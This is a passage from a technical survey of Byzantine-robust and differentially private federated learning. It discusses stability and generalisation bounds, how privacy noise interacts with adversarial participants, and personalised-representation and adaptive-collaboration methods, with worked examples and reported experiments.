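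| Adversarial participants | s | Best γT, in units of D/C | Bound, in units of DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 10 poisoned among 1,000 | 0.010 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 10 Byzantine among 1,000 (κ = 0.01) | 0.10 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 1 Byzantine among 5 (κ = 1/3) | 0.58 | 0.66 | 1.52 |

With 1% of participants Byzantine, the guarantee is nearly vacuous, and unlimited records would improve it by less than 0.1%. The bound exceeds DC once more than about one participant in eighteen is Byzantine.

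If the heterogeneity G is a tenth of C, the adversarial part of s shrinks tenfold and the figure in the third row drops to 0.20. That figure would also drop, to about 0.28, if no Byzantine attack were stronger than the best one known for small f.

A penalty can replace the limit on training length. Suppose the participants add (μ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to their losses, where θ₀ is the starting model. Every loss is then strongly convex, so the stability stays below 2C²s/μ however long training runs, but the penalty raises the final training loss by at most μD²/2. The sum of these two terms is smallest at μ = 2C√s/D, where it is again 2DC√s. With κ = 0.01, the adversarial floor κG²/(2μ) adds less than 0.01DC, so almost all of the bound's weakness comes from the stability term.

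When the losses are already strongly convex, training soon stops improving the guarantee. Boudou and colleagues give a sufficient number of rounds for smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging under data poisoning. With 10 poisoned participants among 1,000 and L/μ = 10, their formula gives about 24 rounds. After that the expected excess risk is of order

(C²/μ)(f/(n − 2f) + 1/((n − 2f)m)).

### The trade-off without attackers

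Stability trades off against speed even when every participant is honest. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, give lower bounds on the sum of stability and optimisation error for any iterative algorithm trained on N records, with each term taken at its worst over a class of losses and distributions. For smooth convex losses, the sum is at least of order 1/√N after any number of rounds. For strongly convex losses, it is at least of order 1/N.

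The sum is an upper bound on the excess risk, and no method can guarantee an excess risk below a certain statistical limit, so the sum cannot be below that limit. The same reasoning holds under attack, where the limit is the lowest excess risk that any method can guarantee against those attackers.

This also limits how fast a stable algorithm can converge. Suppose its stability is at most a(T)/N and its optimisation error does not depend on N. The optimisation error is then at least c/√N − a(T)/N for every N, where c is a constant. Choosing N = (2a(T)/c)² gives a lower bound of c²/(4a(T)). For gradient descent, a(T) is proportional to T, so its optimisation error cannot fall faster than 1/T, which is the rate it achieves.

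For quadratic losses, Nesterov's acceleration saves computation without improving the final guarantee. It converges at the faster rate 1/T², but its stability bound is of order T²/N. If we ignore constants, the sum of the two bounds on 10,000 records is smallest after 100 rounds for gradient descent and after 10 for the accelerated method, and the minimum is the same for both.

Chen, Jin and Yu conjectured that the T²/N bound holds for all smooth convex losses, but later work refuted this. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026), the instability of Nesterov's method can grow at least exponentially with the number of rounds. This instability matters for training under attack because Shi and colleagues use Nesterov's acceleration to reach the smallest possible error floor but analyse only the optimisation error.

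Ordinary momentum seems to harm stability less. For quadratic losses and a fixed momentum coefficient, Chen, Jin and Yu prove a stability bound of order T/N, as for gradient descent. Momentum may still worsen generalisation, since *Algorithmic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) finds that, for quadratic losses, the generalisation bound is always larger with momentum than without. Boudou and colleagues expect momentum to leave unchanged the contrast between √κ for Byzantine participants and f/(n − f) for poisoned ones, but they have not worked out the full analysis.

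In practice, participants can limit the training length by early stopping, which means halting before the training loss reaches its minimum. Chen, Jin and Yu note that even Nesterov's method can remain stable if training stops early. However, the 1.6D/C in the table is not a guide to when to stop. Ye and Ling note that the generalisation error usually levels off in experiments, while the bounds for losses without strong convexity grow without limit. They regard such bounds as meaningful only for short training.

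### Does the generalisation error survive unlimited data?

Ye and Ling conclude that under Byzantine attack the generalisation error cannot vanish, even with infinitely many training records. They infer this from the terms in their decentralised bounds that do not depend on m. But these are upper bounds, so the error could still go to zero even if the bounds do not.

They also suggest, as an intuition, that Byzantine messages act like corrupted records that nobody can fully remove, so the contaminated data do not represent the true distribution. This explains why the trained model may be bad, but not why its loss on honest training records should differ from its loss on fresh honest records.

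Uniform convergence settles the question for classes of limited richness. Suppose the class contains K models, the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the honest participants hold N = (n − f)m independent records. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given model's empirical and population risks differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Adding this up over all K models shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class has a gap of at most

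√(log(2K/δ)/(2N)).

Attackers may read every record and steer training to any of the K models in the class. If each model has 100 parameters of 32 bits, K = 2³²⁰⁰. With 95% confidence, the gap for every model in the class is at most 0.33 when the number of honest records, N, is 10,000, and at most 0.033 when N is a million. This bound goes to zero as N grows.

For linear models such as logistic regression, if training keeps every model within a distance D of the start, the expected generalisation error is at most 2CD/√N. This bound does not depend on the number of parameters or on how many participants are Byzantine. With N = 10,000 records, it is 0.02CD.

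Without attackers, the stability bound for gradient descent is smaller than the uniform convergence bound as long as γT is below 100D/C, a range that includes the best training length in the table. Chen, Jin and Yu found the same advantage early in training in a simulated logistic regression. Stability has this advantage because the uniform convergence bound is the same in round 1, when the model has hardly moved, as in round 1,000. With κ = 0.01, however, the stability bound is smaller only while γT is below 0.1D/C, which is too short for honest gradients to move the model more than a tenth of the way to θₛ.

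So 0.63DC greatly overstates the error for logistic regression. When uniform convergence bounds the generalisation error, the participants can use a weaker penalty, because the penalty only has to limit the adversarial floor. With μ = √κ·G/D, the penalty term μD²/2 and the floor κG²/(2μ) add up to √κ·GD, which is at most 0.1DC. The total is roughly 0.12DC, most of which is optimisation error.

### Why stability can stay large while the generalisation error shrinks

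Boudou and colleagues proved that a Byzantine attack can keep the stability large for any m. This does not contradict the argument above, because stability and generalisation error measure different things. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) notes that, for algorithms that ignore the order of the records, the generalisation error equals the average change in the loss on a record when a fresh one replaces it in training. Uniform stability measures the worst-case change in the loss.

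A lemma by Boudou and colleagues gives the exact relation in the setting of their numerical check, where every honest participant holds one record and the loss is zθ. Only one record is uncertain, and it is 0 or −C with equal probability. Training returns a model θ₀ if that record is 0 and θ₁ if it is −C, and the attackers may influence both models.

Only the uncertain record contributes to the generalisation error, and its expected value is −C/2.

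- If the record is 0, the population risk minus the empirical risk is −Cθ₀/(2(n − f)).
- If the record is −C, the difference is (−Cθ₁/2 + Cθ₁)/(n − f), which equals Cθ₁/(2(n − f)).

The average of the two is

C(θ₁ − θ₀)/(4(n − f)).

The stability is the largest value of |z(θ₁ − θ₀)| for z between −C and C, which is C|θ₁ − θ₀|. The size of the generalisation error is therefore the stability divided by 4(n − f), for any algorithm and any attack. It is 1/40 of the stability with 10 honest participants and 1/4,000 with 1,000. If the share of attackers stays fixed as the group grows, the generalisation error in this construction falls even if the stability does not.

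The lemma still supports the comparison between Byzantine participants and data poisoning, because the divisor is the same for both, but it does not support the claim that either causes a generalisation error that would remain even with unlimited data.

Collecting more records per participant has a similar effect. In the earlier attack on three hospitals, the Byzantine hospital could separate two training runs by nearly 4γC per round, whatever the value of m. With a linear loss, the generalisation error is the average of the product of θ̂ and the difference between the expected and actual mean of the honest records. The aggregation rule's output is at most 2C in magnitude, so |θ̂| is at most 2γCT if training starts at 0. With 1,000 images at each of the two honest hospitals, the mean of the 2,000 records has a standard deviation of at most 0.022C. The generalisation error is therefore at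 most about 0.045γC²T, roughly a ninetieth of the stability, and this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

Sometimes even the stability vanishes as the number of records per participant, m, grows. Suppose each participant trains on one random record per round. As Boudou and colleagues show, the replaced record comes up within T rounds with probability at most T/m. Otherwise, the two runs are identical and the attackers have nothing to react to. With a loss between 0 and 1, the stability is then at most T/m under any attack, or 0.01 for 100 rounds and 10,000 records per participant. Their lower bounds for random records exclude this case because they require T to be at least of order m. Privacy noise can have a similar effect. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* gives a stability bound that falls like 1/m despite Byzantine participants,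 for noise of a fixed size, a fixed number of rounds and a bounded loss.

### What unlimited data cannot remove

Ye and Ling are right that some error can remain, but when the model class has limited richness, that error is optimisation error. In the earlier example of ten participants, an attacker can behave like an honest participant with a different distribution, so the excess loss is at least 1/128 in one of the two cases even if the server knows every participant's distribution exactly.

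If all honest participants have the same distribution, this floor also disappears as m grows, but not when only the number of participants grows, as the rates of Yin and colleagues show.

Ye and colleagues (2025) also conclude that the attackers' effect on the generalisation error does not depend on the sample size. Their proof bounds the generalisation error by a measure of stability plus a multiple of the training loss. A floor in the training loss therefore produces a floor in the bound, whether or not the generalisation error itself has one.

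### Large neural networks

Uniform convergence is much less useful for large neural networks. A network with ten million 32-bit parameters is one of 2^320,000,000 possible models. With 50,000 honest images, the bound above is about 47, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only with more than 110 million images. Finer measures of richness than the number of models usually leave the bound too loose to help as well.

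*Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) notes that stability bounds for non-convex losses usually require step sizes that shrink like 1/t. The first thousand step sizes add up to about 7.5 times the first one, and the first million to only 14.4 times, so a network trained this way would hardly change after the early rounds. The paper bounds the generalisation gap over a reasonable number of rounds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. It assumes that the loss preserves this property and is Lipschitz and approximately smooth.

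Other recent bounds depend on the path that training takes. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) analyses a version of training with added perturbations and splits the bound into two terms. The trajectory term falls in inverse proportion to the number of records, and the flatness term reflects how sharply the loss changes around the trained model. The flatness term is stable as training continues, whereas in earlier bounds it grew with the number of rounds. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 supported the theory.

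*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) also uses flatness, in bounds based on how strongly the trained model depends on individual records. For smooth losses, its method recovers some of the existing stability bounds.

These three papers do not consider adversarial participants, and extending their results to include them would be difficult. Byzantine participants can watch for a particular record and change the whole course of training in response. This makes the outcome of training depend more on individual records, whereas stability bounds require that dependence to be small.

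The average stability that Ye and colleagues use does allow for attackers. It depends on the size of the gradients during training, which normally shrink as the model improves. Without attackers, and with a number of rounds proportional to the total number of records N, it gives a generalisation bound of order

(‖θ₀ − θₛ‖² + σ² + G²)/(μN)

up to logarithms, where θ₀ is again the starting model. A good starting model, less gradient noise and more similar participants all reduce the bound. But the theorem requires strongly convex losses. Ye and colleagues leave general non-convex losses under Byzantine attack as an open question, and Boudou and colleagues also list this kind of average stability as future work.

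Testing a finished network on held-out images is currently more informative than any of these bounds. With 1,000 images that were not used to train or choose the model, a measured accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, whatever the attackers did during training.

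## What privacy noise does to each error

Keeping X-rays inside a hospital does not by itself keep them private. In their paper on the privacy trilemma, Allouah and colleagues note that a server can infer sensitive facts from the gradients it receives and sometimes reconstruct individual records. Participants can guard against this by adding random noise to the gradients they send, but the noise affects both optimisation and generalisation error.

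### Local differential privacy

The usual standard is local differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two versions of a hospital's dataset that differ in one record, and let O be any set of message histories that the hospital might produce during training. The hospital's messages are (ε, δ)-private if

P(messages in O, given D) ≤ e^ε · P(messages in O, given D′) + δ.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. A second number, δ, is a small allowance for failure, such as 10⁻⁵. Ignoring δ, a budget of 0.1 means that changing one record can make any observation at most about 11% more likely. The limit is a factor of 2.7 with a budget of 1 and 22,000 with a budget of 10. "Local" means that each participant adds the noise before sending anything, so the guarantee holds against a server that follows the algorithm but tries to learn what it can.

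How much noise does this take? If no record's gradient is longer than C, replacing one of m records changes the hospital's average gradient by at most 2C/m. To hide this change over T rounds, the hospital adds independent normal noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation

σ_DP = 2C·√(2T·ln(1/δ))/(mε).

The factor √T appears because the server receives new information about the same records in every round. For a hospital with 1,000 images, 100 rounds, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ_DP is about 0.096C. Noise of this size is added to every coordinate, so in a model with 10,000 parameters the noise vector has a length of about 9.6C, nearly ten times that of the longest possible gradient.

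### Why noise gives attackers cover

The problem arises even in a simple survey. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) uses the example of randomised response, in which each person's true answer is +1 or −1. Suppose each person sends the true answer with probability 55% and the opposite one otherwise, which gives a privacy budget of about 0.2. The average message is then a tenth of the average true answer, so the server multiplies it by ten.

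This also multiplies attackers' influence by ten. If 10 people out of 1,000 lie about their answer but randomise it honestly, they can shift the estimate by 0.02 on average. If they instead always send +1 where they would have sent −1, they shift it by 0.2. Cheu and colleagues prove that every private protocol in which each person sends a single message has this weakness, up to constant factors. Privacy therefore increases how much further attackers can shift the estimate by corrupting messages than by corrupting data.

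During training, noise spreads out the honest vectors, which makes malicious vectors harder to tell apart from them. The noise adds about dσ_DP² to the ordinary variance, where d is the number of parameters. It adds only on the order of σ_DP²(1 + d/(n − f)) to the variance in the direction of greatest spread, where n − f is the number of honest participants. With 100 honest participants and a million parameters, the second figure is about a hundred times smaller. Rules that satisfy the spectral form of robustness, such as smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging, benefit from this difference.

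Earlier work lacked such a rule. *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD* (2021), the first theoretical study of combining the two, found that simply adding noise and then aggregating robustly gives guarantees that weaken as the number of model parameters grows.

### The conflict between privacy, robustness and optimisation

Allouah and colleagues proved that any algorithm that is both private and robust has a worst-case optimisation error of at least the order of

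d/(nε²m²) + (f/n)/(ε²m²) + (f/n)·G²,

leaving out logarithms. The term with d is the cost of privacy alone, and the term with G² is the adversarial floor. The term (f/n)/(ε²m²) is an extra cost that appears only when an algorithm has to be private and robust at once.

The extra error can be derived from an example in which one participant has m private numbers, f participants have records that are all −1, and the other n − f − 1 have records that are all +1. The server does not know who is honest, so a robust algorithm must come close to the average of every group of n − f participants. Allouah and colleagues show that its output then also gives an estimate of the private numbers' average, with a squared error of about (n − f)/(f + 1) times the algorithm's own error. But a private method cannot estimate an average of m numbers with a squared error below the order of 1/(ε²m²). The algorithm's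 own error must therefore be at least about (f + 1)/(n − f) times 1/(ε²m²), which grows with f because the output of an algorithm that tolerates more attackers reveals more about any one participant.

The extra error is smaller than the error from privacy alone whenever the model has more parameters than there are attackers, which is nearly always. With 100 participants, 10 attackers and 1,000 parameters, the extra error is 0.1 and the error from privacy alone is 10, in units of 1/(ε²m²). This assumes a good aggregation rule. For the median, the upper bound on the extra error is multiplied by the number of parameters, which raises it from 0.1 to 100.

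For smooth and strongly convex losses, Allouah and colleagues match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, using an algorithm that combines noisy gradients, local momentum and smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging. Longer training does not remove the privacy terms, because the noise's contribution is proportional to σ_DP²/T and σ_DP² itself grows in proportion to T.

The proof of the lower bound covers only small values of ε. For the term with d, ε must be at most 1/(4√(2n·ln(m + 1))), which is 0.03 for five hospitals with 1,000 images each. For the extra term, ε only has to be below 1, but practical budgets are often larger than that too. The conflict between privacy and robustness also depends on the server being curious. If participants trust the server and only want to protect the published model, privacy and robustness can help each other, according to work that Allouah and colleagues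 cite.

Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, drop the assumption of bounded gradients and allow non-convex losses. Each participant keeps a running estimate of its gradient and sends a noisy correction of limited length. The bound on the squared gradient grows with the sum

√d/(ε√(n − f)) + √κ·√d/ε + √κ.

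Here the joint term, √κ·√d/ε, is √(κ(n − f)) times the term for privacy alone. If κ is about f/n, this ratio is roughly √f, so the joint term dominates once there are several attackers. Islamov and colleagues describe their analysis as essentially tight, but the joint term in the lower bound does not grow with d. The discrepancy probably arises because they measure robustness by the average variance, which includes the noise in all d directions.

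### Noise and stability

Noise makes the trained model depend less on any single record, so it might be expected to reduce the generalisation error. Boudou and colleagues test this expectation under attack in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*. They study the trilemma paper's algorithm without momentum, so each honest participant sends its gradient plus fresh normal noise. The server keeps the model within a permitted set.

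For convex losses, they prove a stability of at most

2γC²T·(1/((n − f)m) + √κ + √κ·(σ_DP/C)·√(1 + d/(n − f))),

up to constants. Without noise, this is the earlier bound for Byzantine participants. The new term is a product of robustness and noise, and it disappears if either κ or σ_DP is zero.

The proof again compares two training runs that differ in one record, now with the same random noise in both. The noise shifts both models equally under plain averaging, but under a robust rule it can separate them, because it increases the spread of the honest vectors and therefore the error that attackers can cause in each run. For the five hospitals, with the noise calculated above and 10,000 parameters, the new term is 4.8√κ, which makes the adversarial part of the bound almost six times as large.

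Privacy also provides a bound of its own. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, any (ε, δ)-private algorithm has a stability of at most

e^ε − 1 + δ.

This bound holds whatever the attackers do, because they can react only to the noisy messages they see. It is close to ε when ε is small (about 0.105 for ε = 0.1) and uninformative once ε exceeds 0.69. Because ε is inversely proportional to the noise, this bound shrinks as the noise grows, so the smaller of the two bounds rises with the noise at first and later falls towards zero.

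### Why the effect reverses

Boudou and colleagues explain the reversal with an attack in two phases. The attackers know every honest record except one, as the definition of privacy allows. First they watch the noisy gradients of the participant who may hold that record, and average them over many rounds to decide whether the record is there. Then they push the model in one direction if they think the record is present and the opposite direction if not. They push as hard as they can without the aggregation rule discarding their vectors.

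More privacy noise spreads the honest participants' vectors further apart, which lets attackers push harder. But it also makes the record harder to detect, and attackers who cannot detect it don't know which way to push. The instability is at least the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that the attack succeeds.

With weak privacy, this probability stays above a fixed level, so the instability grows in proportion to the noise. With strong privacy, detection becomes little better than guessing. The change comes when σ_DP is of order C√T/m, because the noise averaged over T rounds is then about as large as one record's effect on the gradient, C/m.

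The change is gradual. Suppose δ = 10⁻⁵, the attackers watch half of the training, and they set their threshold midway between the two possible means. Changing the record then changes their verdict with probability 68% for ε = 27, 10% for ε = 3.4, 3% for ε = 1 and 0.3% for ε = 0.1.

The instability's decline towards zero depends on a bounded loss as well as on privacy noise making the record undetectable. In the construction, the push grows in proportion to σ_DP while the probability of success shrinks in proportion to 1/σ_DP, so their product levels off. The product falls only once the model reaches the edge of the permitted set and cannot move any further.

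The lower bound that matches the rising part holds for smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging. It requires f/(n − f) to stay above a fixed constant, so it does not show how fast the noise term shrinks when attackers are rare. For models with more than one parameter, the constants in Boudou and colleagues' appendix also require at least 50,000 honest participants, and over a million if a fifth of all participants are adversarial, although they call the technical conditions fairly mild. These thresholds probably come from the method of proof rather than any real limit on the attack.

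Stability bounds can overstate the generalisation error with privacy noise, as they do without it. The uniform convergence bound for linear models applies at any noise level and grows only if the noise moves the model further from its starting point.

### Experiments with nine noise levels

Boudou and colleagues ran experiments with 7 participants, one of them Byzantine unless stated otherwise, and 200 records per honest participant. They used logistic regression on synthetic data and MNIST, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In each round, the attacker searched for the most damaging vector that smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging would still accept. They tested nine values of the noise multiplier, √(ln(1/δ))/ε, from 0.125 to 32.

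On the synthetic data and MNIST, the generalisation error first grew roughly in proportion to the noise and then fell, as the theory predicts. Runs varied so much that this pattern was visible only in the average over many of them. CIFAR-10 showed a similar but less clear pattern, although the theory does not cover neural networks.

Other predictions were less accurate. With weak privacy, models with more parameters generalised worse, but the effect did not follow the predicted square root. With strong privacy, the number of parameters had an irregular effect. The noise level at which the error began to fall also depended on the number of attackers.

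The table gives accuracy in per cent for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the budgets that correspond to δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Noise multiplier | ε | MNIST, training | MNIST, test | CIFAR-10, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 27 | 82.8 | 80.1 | 29.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 79.9 | 77.1 | 27.3 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 17.8 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 31.2 | 30.0 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 14.5 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
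| 32 | 0.11 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

Under the heaviest noise, training and test accuracy on MNIST are almost equal only because both are at the level of guessing. Like the coin-tossing classifier, such a model has almost no generalisation error and a very large optimisation error. When ε is low enough for the privacy bound on stability to be informative, test accuracy is already below 30%. Participants with more data would do better at the same ε, since the noise is proportional to 1/m.

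The gap between training and test accuracy on MNIST also never rises noticeably. It is about 2.7 percentage points at the lowest noise level and shrinks from a noise multiplier of 1 onwards. The initial rise therefore appears in the loss, which the theory concerns, but not in the accuracy.

The comparison between different numbers of attackers needs similar care. On the synthetic data, the generalisation error rose sharply with three attackers, which Boudou and colleagues take as support for the change in their bounds at f = n/3. But the models trained with two or three attackers had already failed. With the lightest noise, test accuracy was 59% with one attacker, 11% with two and 0.5% with three.

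The experiments also do not test the explanation for the reversal. Their attack searches for damaging vectors and does not try to detect a particular record, so a failure of detection cannot explain why the error fell. A simpler explanation is that heavy noise makes the model hardly depend on the data.

Boudou and colleagues conclude that practical privacy budgets usually lie in the weak regime, where more noise harms generalisation. Budgets in other experiments fit this view, such as the values from 3 to 23 that Islamov and colleagues tested on MNIST. Participants who want a useful model therefore cannot rely on privacy noise to offset attackers' effect on generalisation.

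### Noise that cancels between participants

Participants can reduce the accuracy lost to privacy noise by adding noise that mostly cancels when the server averages their messages. In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025), every pair of participants agrees on a secret random seed before training. In each round, both members of a pair generate the same noise vector from their seed. One adds it to its gradient and the other subtracts it. Each participant also adds a little independent noise.

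Each message still looks noisy to the server, but the noise that honest participants share with each other cancels when their messages are summed. An honest participant may also be paired with a malicious one, who may reveal their shared seed to the server. The server can then remove the noise generated from that seed, but not the noise that the honest participant shares with other honest participants.

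The guarantee here covers a participant's whole dataset rather than one record, so m does not appear in the rates. Ignoring logarithms, the privacy cost in the optimisation error is of order

(f + 1)d/(n²ε²),

compared with d/(nε²) for local privacy and d/(n²ε²) if a trusted server adds the noise. With 5 attackers among 100 participants, the shared seeds reduce the cost about 17-fold compared with local privacy, and a trusted server would reduce it another sixfold. If the number of attackers grows in proportion to the group, the advantage over local privacy is only a constant factor.

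These rates require an aggregation rule that works with noise in many dimensions. Allouah and colleagues use a version of filtering that needs an upper limit on the number of attackers but no variance threshold. It returns the weighted average from the step where the maximum variance across all directions was lowest. With the trimmed mean instead, the proven bound on the extra error would be n times as large.

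The experiments used 100 participants with similar data, including 5 or 10 attackers. With 5 attackers who kept their seeds secret, accuracy was 83% on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Training with a trusted server and no attackers did equally well. When the attackers revealed their seeds, accuracy on MNIST fell by 8 points. Plain averaging under local privacy reached only about 30%. However, the privacy budgets were between 26 and 40, and e²⁶ is about 200 billion, so the formal protection was very weak.

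Allouah and colleagues bound only the optimisation error. Shared seeds would probably improve the stability bound less, because its noise term depends on how far apart the individual messages are. Each message still needs enough noise to hide its sender's data, so the messages remain about as spread out as under local privacy, and attackers can hide among them just as easily.

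## Ways to weaken the trade-off

The adversarial floor κG² is often large because honest participants differ. No aggregation rule can lower κ below f/(n − 2f), but participants can lower G by changing what they share or who they share it with. Allouah and colleagues give the group's loss only a weight λ, which reduces the floor's effect but also loses part of the benefit of collaborating.

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) traces G to the data for linear regression. Each honest participant i has labels that are a linear function of its inputs, with its own true coefficients θᵢ, plus noise. The inputs have the same scale in every direction and for every participant. With squared loss, participant i's expected gradient at a model θ is then 2(θ − θᵢ), so the difference between two honest participants' expected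 gradients does not depend on θ. If V is the variance of the true coefficients across honest participants, G² is 4V and the floor κG²/(2μ) is κV.

V is also the average extra loss that honest participants incur by using one common model instead of their own coefficients. With κ = 1/3, attackers can increase that extra loss by a third. More data reduces neither V nor the amount attackers can add.

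More data does reduce B², the part of the disagreement that grows with the gradient. Here B² comes only from small batches and is inversely proportional to the number of fresh records per round, so with enough records κB² stays below 1 for any fixed κ. This result depends on the assumption about the inputs, which gives every participant's loss the same curvature. No amount of data would have helped in the earlier example where six of ten hospitals had flat losses.

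### A shared representation with personal final layers

In their work on robust representation learning, Toso and colleagues split each model into two parts. A shared representation φ(x; w) turns an input x into a short list of features, and all participants train its parameters w together. Each participant then multiplies the features by its own head, a matrix hᵢ that forms the final layer of its network. The hospitals could share the part that detects shapes in an X-ray, while each keeps its own head for turning those shapes into a diagnosis.

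Every round has four steps:

1. The server sends w to the participants.
2. Each participant fits its head to a fresh batch of τ records while keeping w fixed.
3. On a second fresh batch, it computes the gradient of its loss with respect to w, updates its momentum and sends the result.
4. The server combines these vectors with a robust rule and updates w.

The heads never leave the participants, so attackers can influence them only through w.

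Suppose two hospitals predict a health score from two independent measurements, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The true score is 2(x₁ + 0.5x₂) at one hospital and −(x₁ + 0.5x₂) at the other. Their coefficients, (2, 1) and (−1, −0.5), are far apart, so a common linear model would suit neither. But both hospitals can share the feature x₁ + bx₂, with b = 0.5, and each can multiply it by its own head, 2 at the first hospital and −1 at the second.

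Each hospital first fits its head and then computes a gradient for b. If b is slightly wrong, the two gradients have the same sign, and their sizes are in the ratio 4 to 1, the ratio of the squared true heads. Both gradients are zero at b = 0.5. In the earlier notation, G = 0 and B² = 0.36.

For the general method, Toso and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient with respect to w is, with high probability, at most of order

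Δ₀/√T + κ(p/((n − f)τ) + d/τ) + (κ + κ² + (1 + κ)/(n − f))·σ²/√T,

leaving out logarithms and constants such as the label noise. Δ₀ measures the error at the start, p is the number of parameters in w, and σ² bounds the gradient noise. The number d is the larger of p and the number of weights in one head. The bound has no term for differences between participants. The terms with √T vanish with longer training, and the middle term vanishes as batches grow.

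The middle term can still be very large, because d is at least p and its d/τ part does not shrink when more participants join. In the CIFAR-10 experiment below, the representation has hundreds of thousands of parameters and each participant has 500 training images, so d/τ is over 600. The theorem shows which errors can disappear but does not predict the accuracy of such a network.

### What the theorem requires

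The most important condition is that one representation fits every honest participant. If none does, some gradients are nonzero even at the best w, and part of the old error floor returns. Training must also start close to the right representation and stay close to it. The heads must differ enough, and be large enough on average, for the participants' data to determine w.

Each participant needs two fresh batches per round and must fit its head exactly. With batches of τ = 1,000 records, 100 rounds require 200,000 records per participant. Toso and colleagues regard the separate batches as a device for the proof and suggest that participants can split or resample one dataset in practice.

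Finally, κ must be below a threshold that depends on the problem. Larger batches replace this condition in the regression paper, and Toso and colleagues ask whether they could do the same here. A variant of the example with flat losses suggests that larger batches cannot replace it in general. Suppose six of ten hospitals have a true head of 0, so their data contain no information about b. Two honest hospitals have a head of 1 and b = 0.5, while two attackers behave like hospitals with a head of 1 and b = 0.4. The server cannot tell which pair is honest, however many records the hospitals have.

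### How well personal final layers work

Toso and colleagues compared their method with robust training of one common model. They used two aggregation rules, Krum and the trimmed mean, both with nearest-neighbour mixing. The table gives results for the Mimic attack, in which every attacker copies the same honest participant's update and so gives that participant's data too much weight. Its ranges cover both rules.

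| Task | Honest and Byzantine participants per round | Common model | Shared representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 50 and 5 | 46.4–47.2% | 88.5% |
| FEMNIST, accuracy | 50 and 5 | 70.3–70.7% | 92.4–92.5% |
| School exams, mean squared error | 20 and 5 | 0.653 | 0.630 |

Much of the 41-point gain on CIFAR-10 comes from personalisation, which would help even if nobody attacked. Each participant had images from only two of the ten classes, and its test images came from the same two. A head that ignored the images and guessed between those classes would be right about half the time, which is more often than the common model. The comparison also leaves out participants who train alone, so it does not show that participants gained from collaborating.

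The other two tasks provide better evidence of robustness. On FEMNIST, Toso and colleagues kept five attackers and varied the number of honest participants. With a shared representation, accuracy stayed near 90% with only ten honest participants per round, and approached the level reached without an attack as more joined. The common model did much worse under attack, especially when there were few honest participants.

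In the school task, each of 139 London schools predicted its pupils' exam results. When the attackers switched from the Mimic attack to the "a little is enough" attack, the common model's error rose by about 17%, to 0.76 or 0.77, but the error with a shared representation stayed at 0.63.

The school task used squared loss, which the theory covers, but the CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST results in the table are for cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification. Squared loss gave similar accuracy, about 88% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on FEMNIST.

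### Choosing partners by their gradients

Participants can also reduce G by working only with others whose data resemble their own. In *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (Philippenko, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025), each participant reconsiders its partners during training. It sends its current model to the others, who return their gradients at that model. It ignores a partner if the difference between the partner's gradient and its own is at least as long as its own gradient. Among the rest, it gives more weight to partners whose gradients are closer to its own or less noisy.

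Suppose participant i's slope is 1.0 and another participant's is 1.4. The difference, 0.4, is smaller than i's own slope, so i collaborates with the other participant. Later in training, i's slope has fallen to 0.3 and the other's to 0.7. The difference is still 0.4, but it now exceeds i's own slope, so i stops collaborating. Each participant therefore collaborates with many others at first, and with fewer as its model approaches its own optimum.

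Philippenko and colleagues prove that, without adversaries, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy falls roughly in proportion to the number of sufficiently similar partners. On CIFAR-10, with 20 participants in artificial clusters, their method with on-off weights reached a test accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 59.0% for training alone and 30.8% for one common model. On a real heart-disease dataset, the method had almost no advantage over training alone (82.3% against 82.1%).

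They suggest in a closing remark that adaptive selection also improves robustness to adversarial participants, but they neither prove nor test this. The suggestion has some basis. Suppose i knows its exact gradient g and checks every vector v before using it. If v passes, then ‖v − g‖ < ‖g‖, and expanding the square gives v·g > ‖v‖²/2. Every accepted vector is therefore less than 90 degrees from g. A small enough descent step using the average of these vectors still lowers i's loss, so attackers could slow training but not reverse it.

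However, as Philippenko and colleagues point out, a participant with exact gradients would have no reason to collaborate, because partners help only by averaging out noise. In practice, i estimates the similarity from noisy batches and uses different batches for the update. A Byzantine participant could therefore send a helpful gradient for the similarity test and a harmful one for the update. A secure version would have to test the same vectors it uses in the update.

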